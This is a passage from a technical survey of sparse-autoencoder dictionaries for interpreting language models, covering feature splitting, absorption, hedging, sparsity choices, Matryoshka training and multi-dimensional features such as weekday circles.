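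Agreement does not prove that atoms are correct either. Choi and colleagues measured how closely agreement tracks correctness, using artificial data whose true atoms and codes were known. Across methods and conditions, the correlation between agreement among runs and recovery of the truth was 0.90 for atoms and 0.99 for codes. The conditions ranged from easy to very hard, so these figures show that agreement can distinguish a method that works from one that fails, but they don't measure how reliable a particular atom is.

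In one of Song and colleagues' simulations, the learned dictionaries matched the true features closely but matched each other less well. With 160 atoms for 80 true features, the best-matching atoms had an average cosine of 0.95 with the true features but only 0.77 between runs, because each run used its surplus atoms differently. The opposite error, in which runs agree on the wrong atoms, is harder to detect in simulations like these because every artificial vector was a sparse sum of the true atoms, whereas real activation vectors may not have that structure.

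## How atoms change with dictionary size, sparsity and data

Training a dictionary requires choosing how many atoms it will have, how many can be active at once, and which text to train it on. Each choice affects which atoms appear and what activates them, separately from the variation between random seeds. Researchers have distinguished four effects.

| Effect | What happens | Main cause | Worse with |
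|---|---|---|---|
| Feature splitting | Several narrow atoms replace a broad one | Room for more atoms | More atoms |
| Feature absorption | A general atom stays off where a more specific atom has taken over its direction | Pressure for sparse codes | More atoms, fewer active |
| Feature hedging | An atom includes part of a related feature that has no atom of its own | Pressure for low error | Fewer atoms |
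| Wrong sparsity | Atoms mix related features even though the dictionary has room for all of them | A limit on active atoms that doesn't fit the data | A larger mismatch |

Bricken and colleagues were the first to describe splitting. One of their small dictionaries had a single atom for base64 text, and a larger one had three, for letters, digits, and base64 that encodes ASCII characters. Splitting need not be a problem. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a dictionary for Google's Gemma-2-2B with two atoms for tokens that start with L, one for the lowercase letter and one for the capital. Both are easy to find and label, and the finer distinction may be useful for some purposes. Absorption is harder to notice, because the general atom remains and still seems to cover every case.

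### How a general atom acquires gaps

Let s and h be perpendicular unit vectors, where s is the direction for "starts with S" and h is the direction for the word "short". The token "short" always has both features, so its vector is s + h. If we ignore their other features, all other tokens that start with S have the vector s. Two dictionaries reconstruct all these vectors exactly.

| Atoms | Code for "short" | L0 | L1 | Code for other S words |
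|---|---|---|---|---|
| s and h | 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 1, 0 |
| s and (s + h)/√2 | 0, 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 | 1, 0 |

The second dictionary uses one fewer active coefficient whenever "short" appears. Its first atom still points exactly along "starts with S", but it no longer fires on "short". A one-pass encoder can easily produce this gap. If its row for the first atom is s − h, the atom's score is 1 for s and 0 for s + h.

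Chanin and colleagues also examined the dictionaries between these two, in which the "short" atom contains only part of s and the general atom supplies the rest. They proved that on the path from the correct dictionary to the one with the gap, reconstruction stays perfect while the L1 penalty falls steadily, so training can move gradually from the first to the second. The proof compares only the dictionaries on this path, so it doesn't show that the last one is the best possible.

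Absorption is possible here because "short" never appears without "starts with S". In artificial data with four independent features, a sparse autoencoder recovered all four, but absorption occurred when one feature (the specific one) could appear only with another (the general one). Letting the specific feature appear alone 5% of the time weakened absorption but did not remove it. The general feature's atom then had a coefficient of 1.00 when the general feature appeared alone and 0.67 when both appeared.

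To look for absorption in a language model, Chanin and colleagues prompted Gemma-2-2B to name the first letter of words and trained a linear probe for each letter on the activation vectors. They found the atom that best matched each probe. In a dictionary for layer 3 with about 16,000 atoms and an L0 of 59, atom 6510 identified words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", which the probe classified correctly. Atom 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and similar tokens, fired instead. Its cosine with the probe was 0.12, about a fifth of atom 6510's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

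Setting atom 1085 to zero reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than removing any other atom. It had no significant effect if the researchers removed the probe's direction from the atom beforehand. So on this token, the "short" atom carried the information about the first letter, and someone monitoring atom 6510 would have missed it.

Chanin and colleagues counted a case as absorption when the probe was right, none of the letter's main atoms fired, and one other atom aligned with the probe had by far the largest effect on the answer. The absorption rate rose with the number of atoms and with sparsity. They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including some for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. They think this measure underestimates absorption because it misses cases where the main atoms still fire weakly or where several atoms absorb the letter together.

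The measure also fails after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, where the model has already copied the letter to a later position in the prompt. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of standard tests for sparse autoencoders, avoids this problem by measuring how much of the probe's direction each atom supplies, without testing the effect on the model's answer. First letters are still a narrow basis for conclusions about absorption in general, because a token always determines its first letter and most concept hierarchies are presumably looser. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of concepts.

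### Too few atoms

Larger dictionaries have more absorption, but a dictionary with fewer atoms than there are features has a different problem, called feature hedging. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trace it to the reconstruction error.

Suppose a dictionary has only one atom for two perpendicular features. The first feature appears alone in 30% of the vectors, both appear together in 10%, and the second never appears alone. If the atom points along the first feature, the average squared error is 0.10. Tilting it 17 degrees towards the second feature lowers the error to 0.07, because the error falls more on the vectors with both features than it rises on the others. A stronger L1 penalty doesn't prevent the tilt, since the tilted atom fires on the same vectors. If the two features tend not to occur together, the atom includes a negative amount of the second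 feature.

To measure hedging in real dictionaries, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 atoms to a trained dictionary and continued training. They checked how much of the change in the old atoms lay along the new ones, using a copy without extra atoms for comparison. In dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 atoms for Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much worse at 4,096 atoms or fewer, but even the largest dictionary had some. In a separate test, they added a single atom to a dictionary of 8,192. The new atom came to represent style sheets in web pages, and the old atom that lost the most in that direction represented "rel", the HTML attribute that pages use to link style sheets and other files.

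### Too few active atoms

A dictionary with enough atoms for every feature can still combine several features in one atom if too few atoms can be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, showed this with artificial vectors built from 50 perpendicular features with correlated activations. On average, 11 features were active at once. A BatchTopK dictionary with an L0 of 11 recovered all 50 features exactly. With an L0 of 5, every atom was a mixture. With an L0 of 18, some atoms were mixtures but many were correct.

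The dictionary trained with an L0 limit of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the true dictionary had an error of 4.88 under the same limit. Researchers usually compare sparse autoencoders by their reconstruction error at equal sparsity, which here would lead them to reject the correct dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that when the limit is below the true L0, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it wherever it starts. Raising the limit later didn't fully repair the atoms, but starting with too high a limit and lowering it to 11 worked.

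Mixed atoms tend to overlap, so measuring overlap can help find the right L0 for a language model. In the artificial data, the average absolute cosine between pairs of atoms was lowest at the true L0. In dictionaries of 32,768 atoms for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply when the L0 fell below about 200, and performance on more than 100 sparse probing tasks peaked near the same point. Many public dictionaries have an L0 under 100. The average cosine can be nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using it to rule out values that are clearly too low rather than to choose the best one.

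There may be no single correct L0. At an L0 of 750, some atoms for Gemma-2-2B seemed cleaner than at 200, while others seemed more mixed. The first-letter atoms in *A is for Absorption* were most accurate with an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. In the artificial data, every feature had its own atom, but a real dictionary leaves many features out, so the number of active features is a poor guide to how many atoms should be active. Still, if 200 is roughly right for these models, much of the evidence about unstable atoms comes from dictionaries that were too sparse. Gerasimov and colleagues mostly used 64 active atoms, and Nelson and colleagues used 40.

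### Whether atoms are basic units

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) bases the claim in its title on how atoms change with dictionary size. The paper calls a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete, and made of parts that can't be divided further. It argues that small dictionaries are incomplete and that large ones contain atoms that can be divided.

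Their evidence that smaller dictionaries are incomplete comes from "stitching", which means moving atoms from a large dictionary into a small one. They trained eight dictionaries on GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 atoms. Adding an atom whose cosine with every atom in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 usually lowered the reconstruction error, which suggests that the atom carried new information. Adding an atom above that threshold usually raised the error, because the dictionary then represented the same thing twice. Of the 1,536 atoms in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of these responded to "make sure", and the smallest dictionary reconstructed vectors noticeably worse wherever that atom was active.

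Leask and colleagues tested whether atoms can be divided by training a second dictionary on the atoms of the first. It represented 49,152 atoms as sparse sums of 2,304 "meta-atoms", with about four per atom. The atom for Albert Einstein combined meta-atoms for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of an atom's meta-atoms, GPT-4o-mini picked the right atom out of five 73% of the time.

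They attribute this to sparsity, which favors atoms that represent combinations of features. Three colors and three shapes can be represented with six atoms, one for each color and each shape, and two are active for each colored shape. With nine atoms, one for each combination such as "blue square", only one is active.

There is strong evidence that the smaller dictionaries are incomplete, but it doesn't show that no complete dictionary exists. The evidence that atoms can be divided is more mixed. The meta-atoms explained 55% of the variance in the atoms, leaving 45% unexplained. Absorption also predicts a result like the one for Einstein. Because Einstein was always a scientist, a sparse dictionary should add the scientist direction to the Einstein atom, whether or not the model has separate features for the two. Finally, the L0 of the eight dictionaries stayed between 35 and 44 while the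 number of atoms grew 128-fold. If those L0 values were too low, the sparsity setting may have caused the combinations.

### Dorrell's account

Two papers from 2026 offer general explanations for these effects and draw nearly opposite conclusions about larger dictionaries. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, assumes nothing about where the vectors come from and derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must meet. For a pair of atoms in a strict hierarchy, the reasoning can be put like this:

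1. Training minimises squared error plus an L1 penalty. The atoms have length 1, the coefficients can't be negative, and every vector gets its best possible code.
2. At an optimum, no small change to the atoms and codes lowers this loss.
3. Suppose the atom "labrador" fires only when the atom "dog" does. Tilt "labrador" slightly towards "dog", and lower the "dog" coefficient to compensate. The reconstruction is the same, but the L1 norm is smaller unless the atoms already point in the same direction.
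4. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain such a pair.

Splitting and absorption both solve the problem by making the atoms mutually exclusive. Splitting gives each breed its own atom, while absorption keeps the "dog" atom but narrows it to breeds that have no atom of their own. A related effect, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso call hedging, occurs when the dictionary leaves out a feature. If it has an atom for "dog" but none for "labrador", the "dog" atom must include some of the labrador direction.

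Adding atoms strengthens the L1 penalty's pressure to replace combinations of atoms with single atoms. Representing the vector (3,4) with the atoms (1,0) and (0,1) takes coefficients with an L1 norm of 7, while a single atom in the vector's direction, (0.6,0.8), reduces this to 5. Any vector that uses two different atoms could lower its L1 norm in the same way, so a dictionary with enough atoms has an optimal solution with one atom per data point. Vectors on the same ray from the constant term can share an atom. Real dictionaries are far from this limit because they have far fewer atoms than data points.

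Dorrell tested the conditions on a dictionary for GPT-2 Small. None of 14 million pairs of atoms broke the pairwise condition on the web text used for training or on English Wikipedia. Some pairs did break it on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, and violations became more common when the dictionary was applied to layers farther from its own. For example, an atom that represented islands and beaches in web text fired on nested indentation in code, always together with a broader atom for indentation.

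These results support the claim that the objective shapes the atoms, but the pairwise condition is easy to meet. It requires the narrower atom to fire without the broader one at least once, with a coefficient no smaller than (1 − c) times its average over all tokens, where c is the cosine between the atoms. The average includes zeros, so it is tiny for a rare atom, and a single exception is usually enough. The condition therefore rules out strict hierarchies, but usually not a "labrador" atom that fires with "dog" 99% of the time. Dorrell concludes only that splitting is no evidence for or against hierarchies in language models.

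### The atomic account

Peng and colleagues begin with the vectors instead of the objective. Their premises are:

1. Every vector is an exact sum of at most K features from a fixed list of M, with no negative amounts.
2. No small set of feature directions is close to linearly dependent.
3. Every set of K features occurs together, in amounts that vary freely.

From these premises they prove a stronger form of uniqueness than the theorems that fix both the number of atoms and the number active per vector. Among dictionaries that also satisfy the second premise, none can describe every vector exactly with fewer than K active atoms per vector, and any exact dictionary with fewer than M atoms must use at least 2K of them for some vector. The only exact dictionary with M atoms and K active per vector is the true one, apart from the order of its atoms.

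Under the third premise, a combined atom such as "blue square" can't replace separate atoms for "blue" and "square", because a single direction can't describe two features whose proportions vary, as with trees and sidewalks. The second premise excludes Dorrell's extreme case, a dictionary with an atom for every data point, because many of those atoms would be nearly identical.

Real dictionaries are too small to hold every feature and never exact, so the more useful result is what Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle. Let pᵢ be the share of vectors in which feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all the features beyond the m most common. A dictionary of m atoms with K active, whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible, recovers every feature for which

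pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

for some constant C. As m grows, T(m) shrinks and the dictionary recovers more and more of the commonest features. The theorem requires each feature to appear reasonably often without each other feature. A further version covers families in which specific features imply a general one, and guarantees that some atom fires on nearly the right inputs for each of them, though not that its direction is right.

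If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i², the number of features the guarantee covers grows only as the square root of the dictionary size, so quadrupling the dictionary doubles the number. In simulations, dictionaries recovered far more features than the guarantee covers.

### What the atomic account predicted

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which each represent a whole text as one vector. They trained TopK dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms on about 90 million texts, and raised the number of active atoms from 32 in the smallest dictionary to 128 in the largest.

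Of the atoms in the 4,096-atom dictionaries, 73% for the Gemini model and 69% for the Nemotron model had a match in every larger dictionary, with a cosine of at least 0.7. The Gemini results for three sizes, with a second training run for comparison, were:

| Atoms | Matched in a second run of the same size | Matched in every larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 92% | 59% |
| 4,096 | 87% | 73% |
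| 32,768 | 54% | 48% |

At 32,768 atoms, nearly as many atoms persisted in larger dictionaries as persisted when the random seed changed. This suggests that dictionary size was not the main source of disagreement at 32,768 atoms, although this was the easiest test because only two of the dictionaries were larger. More common atoms were also more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

Dictionaries of 16,384 atoms trained on different sets of texts shared 26% to 59% of their atoms. For principal components, the median share was 1% and the highest was 15%, so similar data alone can't explain the agreement between dictionaries. Some of the data sets overlapped, because one of the five was the full collection.

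The third and most surprising prediction was that general atoms which vanish as a dictionary grows would return when it grows further. For each prefix, the table gives the share of words with that prefix on which the Gemini dictionary's atom for "words starting with a" fired.

| Atoms in the dictionary | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
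| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 atoms, separate atoms for "ab", "ap" and "as" were active on those words in place of the general "a" atom, and each also contained some of the direction for "a". At 131,072, the dictionary had both the general atom and the specific ones. Peng and colleagues compare the mixed atoms to molecules that break up into true atoms once the dictionary is large enough. When they allowed 128 active atoms in the smaller dictionaries as well, the dip disappeared, so the main cause was probably the limit on active atoms rather than the number of atoms.

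This example also shows a weakness in the figure of about 70%. The general atom in the 2,048-atom dictionary still pointed mostly along the "a" direction, so cosine comparison would probably count it as the same atom even though it missed most of the words. When Peng and colleagues matched atoms by their activations instead, 60% of the Gemini atoms and 66% of the Nemotron atoms in the 4,096-atom dictionaries persisted. The lower figure for Gemini suggests that some atoms with matching directions behaved differently, but most of the agreement remained.

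### Where the accounts differ

Both accounts predict splitting and absorption in dictionaries that are too small or too sparse, but they make different assumptions and different predictions about the effect of adding atoms.

| | Dorrell | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors | Any data | Exact sparse sums of fixed features |
| Sparsity | A cost for every unit of every coefficient | A limit on the number of active atoms |
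| Atoms | Any directions | No small set nearly dependent |
| Effect of more atoms | Ever finer divisions | General and specific atoms together |
| Tests | Token activations in GPT-2 Small | Embeddings of whole texts |

The sparsity setting probably matters most. An L1 penalty increases whenever the general atom fires, so keeping that atom off when a more specific one fires always reduces the penalty. A limit on the number of active atoms has no such effect until the code reaches the limit. If there is room for both "dog" and "labrador", turning "dog" off brings no benefit. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in a BatchTopK dictionary without an L1 penalty, but their artificial data had 2.14 active features on average and the dictionary allowed only two. Peng and colleagues blame this kind of shortage for splitting.

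The accounts also differ in their assumptions about strength. Suppose half of the "dog" direction moves into the "labrador" atom. A vector with a labrador strength of 1 and a dog strength of 0.2 would need a coefficient of −0.3 on "dog", but the method does not allow negative coefficients. Peng and colleagues assume that such vectors occur, so absorption makes the reconstruction worse. Dorrell's setting has finitely many vectors, so a small enough shift is always possible. First-letter features may be especially prone to absorption, because "starts with S" presumably has about the same strength every time the token "short" appears.

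We don't yet know which assumptions fit language models better. An embedding summarises a whole text, while a residual stream vector must also carry information about one token and its position. Peng and colleagues suggest residual streams as a natural next test.

An experiment could distinguish between the accounts by training dictionaries on a single model's residual stream. The dictionaries would range from a few thousand to several hundred thousand atoms, with an L0 from about 30 to several hundred. Half would use an L1 penalty and half TopK, with two random seeds for each setting. For hierarchies with known labels, the researchers would measure both the precision and the recall of the general atoms. Recall alone would be misleading because Chanin and colleagues found that dictionaries with a high L0 tend to have atoms that fire too often.

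If the atomic account of residual streams is right, general atoms in the TopK dictionaries should lose their gaps once L0 is high enough, and keep both precision and recall as the dictionary grows. If gaps keep widening with size even then, the vectors probably aren't sums of atomic features, or training isn't finding the best dictionary. Artificial data of the same size, with known features, could help distinguish these two explanations. If gaps close under TopK but remain under L1, each account would be right about its own objective. The existing results for Gemma-2-2B can't show which account is right. Absorption was higher with about 65,000 atoms than with 16,000, but both sizes could be in the range where Peng and colleagues expect general atoms to be missing.

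### Matryoshka training as a remedy

Matryoshka training requires the early atoms to reconstruct each vector without the later ones, so the reconstruction error rises if an early general atom is inactive when its feature is present. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested this on artificial data in which specific features appeared only alongside their general feature. In an ordinary sparse autoencoder, the general atom switched off whenever a specific one was active, while in the Matryoshka version it stayed on.

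The benefit carries over to language models. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that Matryoshka dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B had substantially less absorption and splitting than other designs on SAEBench, with competitive reconstruction. They also showed fewer signs of combined atoms like "blue square", which *Tree SAE* (2026) measures by the average cosine between each atom and its nearest neighbour. They were usually the best or close to it at sparse probing and at removing chosen concepts, and their scores held steady or improved as the dictionaries grew. However, they take more computation to train, and the same atoms are not guaranteed to reappear in another run or at another sparsity level.

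Matryoshka training also brings back hedging. The innermost group of atoms is in effect a very small dictionary, and atoms in small dictionaries mix in related features that have no atom of their own. Absorption subtracts specific features from a general atom's encoder row, while hedging adds them. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso therefore gave the inner groups' reconstruction errors an adjustable weight. In artificial data with one general feature and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 made the two effects nearly cancel and produced an almost perfect dictionary.

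On Gemma-2-2B, the researchers used five nested groups, from 128 to 32,768 atoms, and gave each group about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. This scored better than ordinary training and standard Matryoshka training on sparse probing, splitting and one test of removing concepts, and absorption stayed low. On a similar test of removing spurious associations, heavier weights on the inner groups scored better, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They also showed that one weight can't always balance every hierarchy, because the right value depends on the features.

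Matryoshka training therefore reduces absorption effectively, but it does so by imposing an order on the atoms. The inner groups hold whatever lowers the reconstruction error most, which favours common, strong features. A rare general feature, such as one for a little-used family of languages, may end up in the outermost group with its specific features, where nothing prevents absorption. The weighted dictionaries also had only 40 active atoms per token, far below the roughly 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later found best for the same model. If Peng and colleagues are right, an ordinary dictionary with more atoms and a looser limit on how many are active would have much less need for Matryoshka training.

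## Structure that single directions do not capture

A sparse dictionary gives each property one direction and one strength. That suits a property such as "written in Arabic script", which a token has to some degree or not at all. It suits the day of the week less well, because the days form a cycle, and no arrangement of them along a line keeps every pair of consecutive days equally close. If language models store such properties in two or more dimensions, larger dictionaries and better training will not produce a single atom that represents one.

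### Weekdays on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for multi-dimensional features in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They grouped the atoms of sparse autoencoders by cosine similarity, reconstructed activation vectors from one group at a time, and examined the main directions of variation. In one GPT-2 group, the seven days of the week lay in order around a circle. The circle's radius varied along another direction, so the shape was closer to a cone. Another group contained the months, and a third contained the years of the twentieth century.

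A circle lies in a plane, and two coordinates describe any point in a plane, so one could still call it a pair of one-dimensional features. Engels and colleagues therefore define when a feature is reducible. Some rotation and shift must split it into two parts that meet one of these conditions:

- The parts are statistically independent, as the latitude and longitude of places might be.
- The feature is a mixture, in which some of the points lie in fewer dimensions because one part is exactly zero there. Breeds of dog would be an example if each breed had its own direction.

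A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it. Read strictly, the second condition makes seven exact points reducible, since a line can always pass through two of them. In practice, Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes to meeting either condition. The days ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th among 1,000 groups in GPT-2 on a combined irreducibility score.

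These measures are purely statistical, so the next step was to test whether models use the circles in their computations. The prompts were of the form "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

| Model | Weekdays, out of 49 | Months, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the task. For the other two models, Engels and colleagues fitted a circle to the vectors of the starting day. They then moved one vector's point on the circle to a different day and set everything else in the vector to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector with one from a prompt about the other day. When they moved the point inside or outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended on the point's angle. Positions between the days also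 have a meaning, since phrases such as "very early on Monday" landed on the side of Monday nearer Sunday.

The plane found by grouping atoms also worked in the same test. At layer 8 of Mistral it did slightly worse than a plane fitted directly to the prompts, but it also worked two layers earlier, where the fitted plane had no effect. The dictionary had therefore preserved the circle, although no single atom represented it.

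The result contradicts only the part of the linear representation hypothesis that says each feature is one-dimensional. The circle lies in a plane and adds to the rest of the vector like any other feature, but representing it takes two numbers instead of one. Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable examples, and could not tell whether such features are rare or their search missed them.

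### How rays cover a circle

Most sparse autoencoders allow only non-negative coefficients, so each atom covers a ray from the origin. Two atoms can reach only the wedge between their rays, and covering a full circle around the origin takes at least three. If the atoms are evenly spaced, every point on the circle has an exact code that uses its two neighbouring atoms. The table gives the average L1 norm of that code for a circle of radius 1, and the average squared error if only the nearest atom may be active.

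| Atoms on the circle | L1 with two active | Error with one active |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.27 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| 24 | 1.01 | 0.006 |

Both columns keep falling, so each extra atom still improves the training objective, and each atom is active on a shorter arc as more are added. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling until dozens of atoms covered the circle.

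Seven atoms can encode each day of the week exactly, with one active atom per day. The atom for Wednesday would fire only on "Wednesday" and would pass any test of its label. But the label leaves out the cyclic order of the days, which is represented only in the angles between the atoms. Neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart, so adding the Wednesday atom to a vector for Monday gives a vector that points exactly at Tuesday.

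*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters to break lines in fixed-width text. The model represents the character count along a curved path, and families of atoms divide that path into stretches, much as place cells in an animal's brain fire at particular locations. T-Tech's follow-up on open models, *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, also found atoms whose activation rises to a peak and then falls as position increases. Automatic labels for these atoms often missed their role in counting.

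Covering curves this way could also use up the dictionary. Michaud and colleagues simulated a dictionary of 100 million atoms for data with one common curved feature and many rare one-dimensional ones. If the loss on the curved feature falls slowly enough as the feature gets more atoms, that feature takes nearly all of them, and the dictionary learns only 3 million features. But when the distance from the origin also varied, their trained autoencoders stopped adding atoms early. The cone that Engels and colleagues found has this kind of variation, which is a reason to expect the milder outcome. Michaud and colleagues leave the question open for real models.

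### Compact groups or many patches

A dictionary does not have to cover a curve in patches. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, use "concept manifold" for a curved, low-dimensional set of points that represents the values of one concept, and distinguish three outcomes:

- In compact capture, a small fixed group of atoms is active all over the manifold, and their coefficients give the position on it.
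- In shattering, each patch has its own atoms, which are rarely active together.
- In dilution, many atoms cover overlapping patches, and no small group accounts for the whole.

An ideal sparse coder provably achieves compact capture if k atoms span the manifold's space, the reconstruction error is low, and every pair of atoms has a cosine similarity below 1/(2k − 1). For a plane, where k = 2, that limit is ⅓. Neighbouring atoms in a set of seven weekday atoms have a cosine similarity of 0.62, so the theorem does not apply to a dictionary that contains them.

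In artificial data with 48 known manifolds, compact capture was best when about four atoms could be active. Bhalla and colleagues then trained five kinds of autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B, including TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka versions. For concepts such as temperature, colour and the days of the week, they selected atoms one at a time to reconstruct the manifold. The reconstruction kept improving well beyond the number of atoms compact capture would need, so they concluded that these dictionaries dilute manifolds. The dictionaries allowed 64 to 256 active atoms. In the artificial data, allowing too many active atoms caused dilution, but nobody knows how many is too many for Llama.

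For example, some atoms for years fired on years ending in a particular digit, while others indicated the decade. A person could read this code easily, but the neighbouring years 1989 and 1990 would share neither a digit atom nor a decade atom.

Bhalla and colleagues also tried to find the groups without knowing the concepts in advance. Patterns of joint activity separated the atoms for colours, days and temperature, but the cosines between atoms that Engels and colleagues had used did not. The best measures included an Ising model, which estimates whether two atoms tend to fire together or exclude each other after accounting for all the other atoms. This comparison used only three atoms per concept. When applied to a whole dictionary, the method recovered temperature, colour and political bias, and found an unexpected group for measurement uncertainty in scientific text. The failure of cosines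 to separate concepts may explain why Engels and colleagues found so few multi-dimensional features. Bhalla and colleagues still call such grouping a workaround, because atoms involved in several concepts make the patterns less clear.

### The shape each encoder assumes

The encoder also limits which concepts a single atom can pick out. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compares the regions in which atoms can be active. With ReLU or JumpReLU, an atom is active on one side of a flat boundary. If a model placed cold, warm and hot in order along a line, one atom could detect "hot" and another "cold", but any atom active on "warm" would also be active on "cold" or "hot". With TopK, whether an atom is active also depends on the other atoms, which allows more flexible regions, but these still separate concepts by angle. TopK also fixes the number of active atoms,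 regardless of how many dimensions a concept has.

Hindupur and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on clusters of points in a plane, some of which no straight line could separate from the rest. The best ReLU and JumpReLU atoms had an F1 score of 1 for a separable cluster, but never more than 0.5 for an inseparable one. TopK did somewhat poorly on both. A second test used five clusters that occupied from 6 to 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension, while ReLU and JumpReLU used more atoms for clusters with more dimensions.

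An alternative called SpaDE gives each atom a reference point and scores inputs by their distance from it. A function called sparsemax then turns the scores into non-negative coefficients that add up to 1, most of them zero. SpaDE reached an F1 score of 1 on both kinds of cluster, and on parts of speech in small transformers trained on an artificial grammar.

In all these tests, each input belonged to only one concept. A token's activation vector is thought to combine many, and its distance from a reference point depends on all of them, so the advantage may not carry over to large language models. Hindupur and colleagues show that two designs can find different concepts in the same vectors solely because their encoders differ, but they don't claim that SpaDE is best in general.

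### What the reconstruction leaves out

Any structure that does not fit a sparse sum of directions should appear in the reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for this error in GPT-4, in which part of the error remains however many atoms the dictionary has. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) later examined the error in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B.

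A linear map from the original activation vector predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the dictionary. Part of the error should be linearly predictable if the dictionary lacks atoms for some features, because those features remain whole in the error and a linear map can pick them out. The predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew. The size of the error was even more predictable, and large dictionaries mostly failed on the same tokens as small ones.

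The non-linear remainder, by contrast, stayed roughly constant across dictionary sizes in the middle layers when the number of active atoms per token was about the same. It fell somewhat in the other layers that Engels, Smith and Tegmark tested. They also trained new autoencoders on each part of the error. These did slightly worse on the non-linear part, leaving 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and learning atoms that were slightly harder to interpret.

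Recomputing the codes with an iterative method instead of the encoder reduced the total error by only 3% to 5% and left the non-linear part almost unchanged, so the amortisation gap is not the main cause of the error. Restoring either part of the error improved the model's predictions about as much as expected from its size.

Nobody has shown that curved features produce the non-linear remainder. They could contribute, since a linear map can predict only about 5% of the error when eight atoms cover a circle, with one active at a time. But that error shrinks as more atoms cover the circle, so it would stay constant only if larger dictionaries used few of their new atoms for curves. Engels, Smith and Tegmark suggest adding a small dense component to the autoencoder for directions that sparse codes fail to learn.

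### Atoms that are active most of the time

Trained dictionaries also contain atoms that are hardly sparse. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied atoms that fire on 10% to 50% of tokens in dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. To check whether training creates these atoms by accident, they removed the directions that the dense atoms span from the activation vectors and trained a new dictionary on what was left. The new dictionary had almost no dense atoms. Removing the directions of an equal number of sparse atoms did not have this effect, so the dense atoms reflect something already present in the model's activation vectors.

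Most dense atoms come in pairs that point in opposite directions, and each pair represents one quantity that can be positive or negative. Dorrell derived the same split for any variable active more than half the time, if the sparsity penalty is small. The pairs disappear when the method allows negative coefficients.

Sun and colleagues could explain less than half of the dense atoms. Some of the ones they explained track the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text. Others raise the probability of every next token that begins with a certain letter, or fire on nouns, verbs and other content words. One pair represents most of the first principal component, the kind of dominant direction that Delisle and Tan found behind unstable atoms. Another pair tracks how uncertain the model is about the next token, and removing its direction changed that uncertainty.

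The hardest atoms to label are in the middle layers. In one text, an atom fired on facts about casinos and its opposite fired on the search for a buyer. In another, the same two atoms fired on healthcare and on a press conference. Sun and colleagues pushed the model along such directions and had a language model judge which of the two topics the resulting text was closer to. For the most effective pairs, the judge answered "unclear" 2% to 5% of the time when its examples came from the same text, but 53% to 80% of the time when they came from other texts. The direction may work like a register that keeps track of the current topic, whatever it is, though Sun and colleagues can't rule out that it has a general meaning that is hard to put into words.

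### Blocks and hierarchies instead of single atoms

One reply to all this is to keep sparse coding and change its unit. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, divide the dictionary into blocks of a few atoms each:

x = D₁z₁ + D₂z₂ + … + error

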